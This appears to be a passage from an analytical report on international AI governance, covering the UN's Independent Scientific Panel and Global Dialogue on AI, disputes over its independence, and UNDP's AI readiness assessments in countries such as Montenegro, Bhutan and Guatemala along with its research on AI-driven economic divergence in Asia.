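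The brief shows why an annual report would not be enough. In July the Panel had written that, if the trend continued, agents would soon complete software tasks that take people days or weeks, so a yearly assessment could quickly go out of date. Thematic briefs are faster, but Oweke points out that they receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel published this one in an unedited version.

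The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is due in time for it. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. Governments will review the Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). They may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue, although the terms of the Panel's current members run until February 2029. The review comes about four months after the Dialogue, so the co-chairs will probably need to begin consulting governments well before May.

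### Opposition and doubts about independence

The United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

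The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, replied that its members needed a fair part in shaping AI governance.

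The American objection is wrong about the two bodies' powers, since neither can regulate anything. The worry about where they might lead is more reasonable, because governments could later turn common understandings into rules. The opposition amounted to only two votes, but it matters more than that because American companies build many of the most capable models, and the UN cannot make them cooperate if their government opposes its work.

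Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it saw a potential conflict of interest in the Russian nominee. It said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

Governments had already argued over how closely the Panel should be tied to them. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could offer guidance on administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final design is closer to the richer countries' position, since neither governments nor the UN approve the Panel's findings, which are published every year. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, and an assessment takes six to seven years.

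Both designs have drawbacks. Governments that have approved a summary find it harder to disown later, so the AI panel's findings may be easier to ignore. But six years would be far too long for research on AI, and an approval process would give states that host AI companies a chance to soften unwelcome passages. Oweke negotiated for the bloc that wanted the closer link, which may colour his concern about legitimacy. His criticism of the rules is harder to dismiss. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the Panel should set its procedures. The United Kingdom asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

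Independence from companies has proved more awkward for the Panel. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. On 25 September 2026, four days after the Panel announced its brief on the OpenAI incident, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Byline Times article also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

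In its preliminary report, the Panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. It also stated that each member had promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. A financial tie doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding, and much of what the Panel has published is unwelcome to AI companies, but a donor could still influence which risks an expert group emphasises. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, so outsiders cannot easily judge for themselves.

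### Imbalances of power

The 2025 Report is not among the 386 references in the Panel's preliminary report. The only UNDP publication there is a paper on freedom of expression, AI and elections, written jointly with UNESCO. The Secretary-General did cite the 2025 Report in a footnote to his financing options for the Compact. In the 2025 Report's acknowledgements, UNDP's Report Office thanks Sonia Livingstone, who later joined the Panel, and Jin Cui and Prateek Sibal, who later worked for the Panel as rapporteurs.

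Box 5.2 of the 2025 Report presents the Compact as a way to address imbalances of power over AI. So far, the Compact's mechanisms have done more to give countries a say than to reduce companies' control of chips and cloud services. Delegations from most of the world discussed AI governance in Geneva, and a government without its own AI specialists can now read an assessment by experts from every region.

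Control over AI remains highly concentrated. The Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and all other countries had 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. These figures predate the Panel's first meeting, so they are not evidence that it failed. But nothing in resolution 79/325 would directly reduce this concentration, and the fund that might give poorer countries more computing power does not yet exist.

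The Compact is most likely to affect this concentration through cooperation between countries that cannot compete alone. The Panel suggests that coalitions may have to pool data, money, computing power, energy and talent to develop AI, and the 2025 Report gives similar advice. The Dialogue gives these countries a regular place to negotiate such arrangements, but the countries would have to fund and run them themselves.

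## UNDP's AI readiness assessments and digital programmes

UNDP had been offering governments help with AI for more than two years when it published the 2025 Report. UNDP (2023) presented its AI Readiness Assessment as a survey that officials would complete in a workshop. It defined readiness as how prepared a government is to use AI's benefits and limit its risks, both when supporting the AI economy through policy and when using AI in its own services. Oxford Insights, the British consultancy behind the Government AI Readiness Index, helped develop the theory behind the assessment.

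In 2024 UNDP introduced the current name, AI Landscape Assessment (AILA), although its report on Bhutan that year kept the old one. The three original pillars were the government as an enabler of AI, the government as a user of AI, and ethical AI. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment* now calls them AI Ecosystem, AI for Government, and AI Regulation & Ethics. UNDP also used to count regulation as part of the government's role as enabler but now groups it with ethics, so a country's old and new pillar scores are not strictly comparable.

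### How an assessment works

An assessment usually starts with a government request, but UNDP also helps decide where it works. In Europe and Central Asia, it invited its country offices to express interest and then selected countries, according to the slides for UNDP's *AI in Eurasia*.

The assessment team then gathers evidence from documents, global indicators, a questionnaire, interviews and workshops. In Bhutan, over 30 civil servants attended a workshop in 2024, and by its end the team had collected more than 30 survey responses. The team also spoke to over 20 groups, including seven ministries, three academic institutions and five private-sector partners, according to UNDP's *Advancing AI and Data for Sustainable Development in Bhutan* (2024). In Guatemala, ten experts met on 9 September 2025, and 56 people from 35 institutions attended a national workshop the next day, according to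 the Joint SDG Fund's *Guatemala Advances Toward Inclusive and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

UNDP turns this evidence into scores out of 5 and places the country in one of five stages. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment (AIRA) 2024*, the report on Bhutan, lists them as basic, opportunistic, systematic, differentiating and transformational. Judging by the published scores, each stage seems to cover one point on the scale. Guatemala's overall score of 2.0 put it in the second stage and Montenegro's 3.2 on one pillar put it in the fourth, so the stage names can sound more advanced than the scores.

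Finally, UNDP recommends policies and investments, which the government can use to write or revise a national AI strategy.

UNESCO has a similar tool, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which helps countries carry out the recommendation on AI ethics that its member states adopted in 2021. UNESCO's *Viet Nam Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* lists the methodology's five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural. UNESCO's tool starts from that ethical standard, while UNDP's uses UNESCO's framework to guide its ethics pillar and has a separate pillar for how the government itself uses AI.

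UNDP describes its AI assessment and UNESCO's as complementary, but they overlap on law, skills and infrastructure. Viet Nam went through both. Its Ministry of Science and Technology led the UNESCO assessment, which began in August 2024. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* (2025) for Viet Nam followed in April 2025, with the policy institute IPS as partner. The two assessments probably duplicated some work.

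### Montenegro's scores

UNDP carried out the 2024 assessment of Montenegro with the government, including the Ministry of Public Administration. The scores come from UNDP's *The Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment (AILA)* for Montenegro.

| Pillar | Score out of 5 | Stage | Main gaps | Related recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government as user | 2.4 | Systematic | No national AI strategy, little capacity to develop systems in-house | Write a national strategy with clear goals |
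| Government as enabler | 3.2 | Differentiating | Weak rural infrastructure, too few technical skills, little sharing of open data | Upgrade infrastructure, train workers, create an open data portal |
| Ethical AI | 1.4 | Opportunistic | Few ways to audit an AI system or challenge its decisions | Establish a body for AI governance and ethics |

Montenegro's three separate scores are more useful than their average of about 2.3, which would not show how uneven the country's readiness was. It had 4G coverage for 98 per cent of its population, but people there had few means of contesting a decision made by an algorithm.

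Some recommendations only partly address the gaps. An ethics body would not by itself give anyone a right of appeal, which would probably need a change in law or procedure. UNDP also found that the government had no dedicated system for buying AI, but none of UNDP's seven headline recommendations deals with purchasing.

### What Bhutan did next

UNDP published its AI readiness assessment of Bhutan in January 2025. It judged the country's digital infrastructure and policy foundations strong, but found too few skills, too little funding and no comprehensive framework for ethical AI. It recommended a national AI strategy, stronger data governance, training and public awareness work.

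The government soon began acting on this advice. In February, officials of the GovTech Agency, which runs Bhutan's digital government, said they were setting up a central data-sharing platform and drafting a national strategy, according to BBS's *UNDP highlights Bhutan’s AI challenges in new report* (2025). The agency's *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (2025) followed later that year, and the agency wrote that it "directly addresses" the gaps identified in the assessment. The strategy plans uses of AI in eight areas, from agriculture to preserving the Dzongkha language, and promises ethical guidelines, a data governance framework and a national body to govern AI.

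It is hard to tell how much of this the assessment caused, because the agency was drafting its strategy within weeks of UNDP's publication. But officials had taken part in the assessment since mid-2024, so they may have known the findings well before publication.

The GovTech Agency acknowledges that Bhutan has no dedicated budget for AI, and the government's data centre has only a few servers with graphics processors. The agency's main target is for Bhutan to rise from "active" to "systemic" on a maturity model from the consultancy Gartner by the end of the current five-year plan. Because UNDP uses a different scale, a second UNDP assessment would not directly show whether Bhutan had met that target.

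### Adoption before preparation

On 6 July 2026, the day the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, UNDP published *Reading AI Readiness Backwards*, which draws general lessons from 26 country assessments completed between 2024 and 2026. Another 10 were under way. The countries were included because their governments wanted an assessment and the work suited UNDP's priorities there. UNDP does not rank the countries or combine their scores, and it warns that they are not a statistically representative sample.

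UNDP argues that AI readiness can no longer mean preparing for something that has not happened yet, because AI is already entering public services through purchases, suppliers' platforms and individual programmes. An assessment should therefore start with the AI in use, then identify which conditions now hold the country back, where it is becoming dependent on a supplier, and what skills it needs to steer adoption. On this view, unmanaged adoption is a more pressing danger than a lack of adoption.

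UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), published the same day, supports this argument with work in eleven countries and territories. It concludes that many of the most consequential decisions about AI are made outside policy frameworks, in procurement offices, vendor contracts and software updates, and by civil servants without clear guidance. For example, a ministry may acquire an AI feature when a supplier updates software it bought years earlier, without any official having decided to adopt the feature.

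Bhutan provides larger-scale evidence from a 2025 government survey, which drew 2,757 responses from professional and managerial civil servants in 54 agencies. The Star's *AI skills gap in Bhutan's civil service shows urgent training need* (2025) reports that 27.1 per cent of respondents used AI frequently and 40.6 per cent occasionally, and that the survey found a significant gap in AI skills. About two-thirds were using AI in a country that had only just written its strategy. Use without training is not proof of harm, though, and an official who drafts a letter with a chatbot creates much less risk than an agency that buys a system to decide welfare claims.

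### How far to trust the assessments

Governments request these assessments and help produce them. The 2023 questionnaire was explicitly a self-evaluation. In Bhutan, the GovTech Agency worked with UNDP on the assessment, wrote the strategy that followed and will help review its progress. Officials often know best which databases work together, but they may hesitate to report failures in their own ministries.

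Some of the published results are unflattering, such as Montenegro's score of 1.4 for ethics. But a low score can also suit a government, because it strengthens a request for money or assistance. In its slides for Europe and Central Asia, UNDP calls the AILA a "phase one entry point" that leads to more support with implementation. UNDP thus identifies a country's needs and also offers to meet them, which is convenient for the government but gives UNDP a reason to find needs that match its services.

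UNDP recommended national AI strategies for Bhutan, Montenegro, Guatemala and Viet Nam, and it offers to help governments write them. A strategy can keep ministries from working against each other. However, the Joint SDG Fund describes talent as the most critical bottleneck in Guatemala, and a strategy without money for training would do little about that.

The assessments are most reliable on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a country has a data protection law or an AI budget. They are weaker on matters of judgement, such as institutional capacity, for which the evidence may come from a few dozen workshop participants. They also cannot show that UNDP's advice works. To test that, UNDP would need to repeat the assessments after some years, preferably with outside reviewers, and compare the results with those of similar countries that had no assessment.

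### The AI Sprint and other programmes

UNDP's Digital, AI and Innovation Hub launched the AI Sprint in 2025 to help governments adopt AI responsibly. In Europe and Central Asia, its country support covers strategies, assessments, skills, local languages and data, and trust and safety. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* reports more than 60 interventions in over 40 countries. In Ecuador, UNDP drew up a roadmap for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. In Zimbabwe and Ghana, it worked on national strategies and gave officials practical training.

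These totals measure activity rather than results, since a training course and a national strategy could each count as one intervention. Funding comes from several sources. Guatemala's assessment, for instance, is part of a joint programme of UN agencies funded by the Joint SDG Fund, with support from the European Union and 16 governments. The fund had attracted little private money when the Advisory Body examined it.

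The AI Trust and Safety Re-imagination Programme, which produced the research on small states, invites applicants to design safeguards suited to their own communities. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence* says the programme aims to build safety into AI projects in particular sectors and prevent unintended exclusion. In Trinidad and Tobago, UNDP found that procurement was a practical way to steer AI adoption. Even without an AI law, a government can write audit rights and a duty to report failures into its contracts. But a small country is a minor customer for a large technology company, so it might have to buy jointly with its neighbours to get such terms.

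UNDP also leads the AI Hub for Sustainable Development with Italy's enterprise ministry. The G7 has endorsed the Hub, which works with 18 partner countries and aims to strengthen AI development in Africa. Other projects apply AI to UNDP's older work. According to UNDP's *The choice of sustainable development in the age of AI*, the organisation has supported the use of AI in over 60 countries to compare national biodiversity targets with global ones, and more than 25 countries have used its eMonitor+ system to analyse hate speech and disinformation.

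Much of this work depends on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, that other services can build on. UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report explains in Box 6.2 how these systems and AI can support each other. Many AI applications need data from registries held by different ministries, and shared infrastructure can connect these registries. In India, combined data sources allow AI to help farmers, in their own languages, find insurance and subsidies. AI can in turn improve identity checks for manual workers whose fingerprints have worn away.

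The box also cites fraud detection at Stripe, but Stripe is a private payments company, so its success does not show that public systems would do as well. The Office concedes that research on causal links between AI and this infrastructure is limited. Later that year, UNDP's economists also warned that once a welfare system relies on digital identity, anyone without it may lose benefits automatically.

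### The Next Great Divergence

UNDP published *The Next Great Divergence*, a report focused on Asia and the Pacific, on 2 December 2025. Its principal author was Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). The title refers to the period after the Industrial Revolution, when incomes in the first industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest. Many poorer countries have narrowed the gap over the past 50 years, but the report warns that AI could widen it again.

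In a presentation of *The Next Great Divergence*, Philip Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for the region, gives two reasons for the divergence. The first, which he calls a capability gap, is that richer countries have the connections, skills and institutions to benefit from AI sooner. The second, which he calls a vulnerability gap, is that poorer countries have less money to retrain workers who lose their jobs, and may come to depend on foreign systems that they cannot audit. A poorer country could therefore receive fewer of AI's benefits and more of its harms.

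AI reached 1.2 billion users within three years, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*. That share is high because developing countries include very populous middle-income ones such as India. In some high-income economies, two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5 per cent in many low-income countries. Low adoption is still a problem for the poorest countries, even if some of their ministries already use AI without supervision.

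UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) reports that AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific and nearly $1 trillion to the output of ASEAN economies over a decade. Schellekens estimates productivity gains of 3 to 5 per cent in finance but below 1 per cent in agriculture, so economies that rely on farming would gain less even with equal access to AI. He stresses the "huge uncertainty" in such estimates.

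UNDP reports that women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's. It also reports falling employment among young workers in the most exposed roles, but Schellekens's chart uses American data, as does the similar figure the Scientific Panel cited. Schellekens advises caution in his note, although he adds that the patterns hold more widely. A job counts as exposed if AI could do some of its tasks, which doesn't mean the job will disappear.

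The case against divergence is that AI can provide expertise where it is scarce. UNDP's examples include flood forecasts in northeast India that have become twice as accurate, and AI credit scoring in Mongolia that has helped nearly 4,000 businesses borrow over $70 million. Schellekens accepts that AI may help some countries catch up, but expects the forces pulling countries apart to dominate. Newer figures on AI use are consistent with that expectation, though they do not yet show that incomes are diverging. In early 2026, UNDP put generative AI use at 27.5 per cent of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South, with the gap widening.

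Schellekens advises countries with the least capacity to start with electricity, internet access, cheap devices, AI that works offline and simple ways to correct mistakes. Countries with more capacity should move from pilot projects to national systems, and the most advanced should promote competition and build resources that their neighbours can share. This order makes sense in a region where only one in four urban residents, and fewer than one in five rural residents, can use basic spreadsheet functions.

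### Links to the 2025 Report

UNDP's readiness work predates the 2025 Report. The original assessment dates from 2023 and the AILA from 2024, and UNDP had published its studies of Bhutan and Viet Nam before the Report appeared. The Digital, AI and Innovation Hub formally linked the readiness work to the Report on 15 May 2025, nine days after the Report's publication, with UNDP's *2025 Human Development Report - Policy Response* (2025).

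Later programmes refer to the report more directly. In its strategic plan for 2026 to 2029, UNDP (2025) cites the report on countries' demand for digital skills. *Seeing Around the Bend* credits it with placing people at the centre of the transition to AI. The AI Hub with Italy builds AI ecosystems through partnerships, an approach the report covers in Box 6.4. The 2025 Report's acknowledgements thank Muthukrishna and Schellekens, who also worked on *The Next Great Divergence*.

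The slides on the AI Sprint in Europe and Central Asia open with a simplified version of the report's key messages. UNDP states there that two-thirds of people expect to use AI within a year, and that most see it as raising productivity rather than destroying jobs. The two-thirds figure excludes the very high HDI group, which includes Montenegro and several of its neighbours, and many respondents expected AI to automate their work as well as augment it.

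The report's main economic idea has had less visible influence on the assessments. UNDP's description of the AILA covers data, skills, infrastructure, public services and safeguards, but not whether AI supports workers or replaces them. A government could therefore score well on all three pillars while employers in the country used AI mainly to cut staff. If UNDP added questions about how AI changes people's jobs, it could test in each country whether the "complementarity economy" that the Report Office hopes for is emerging.
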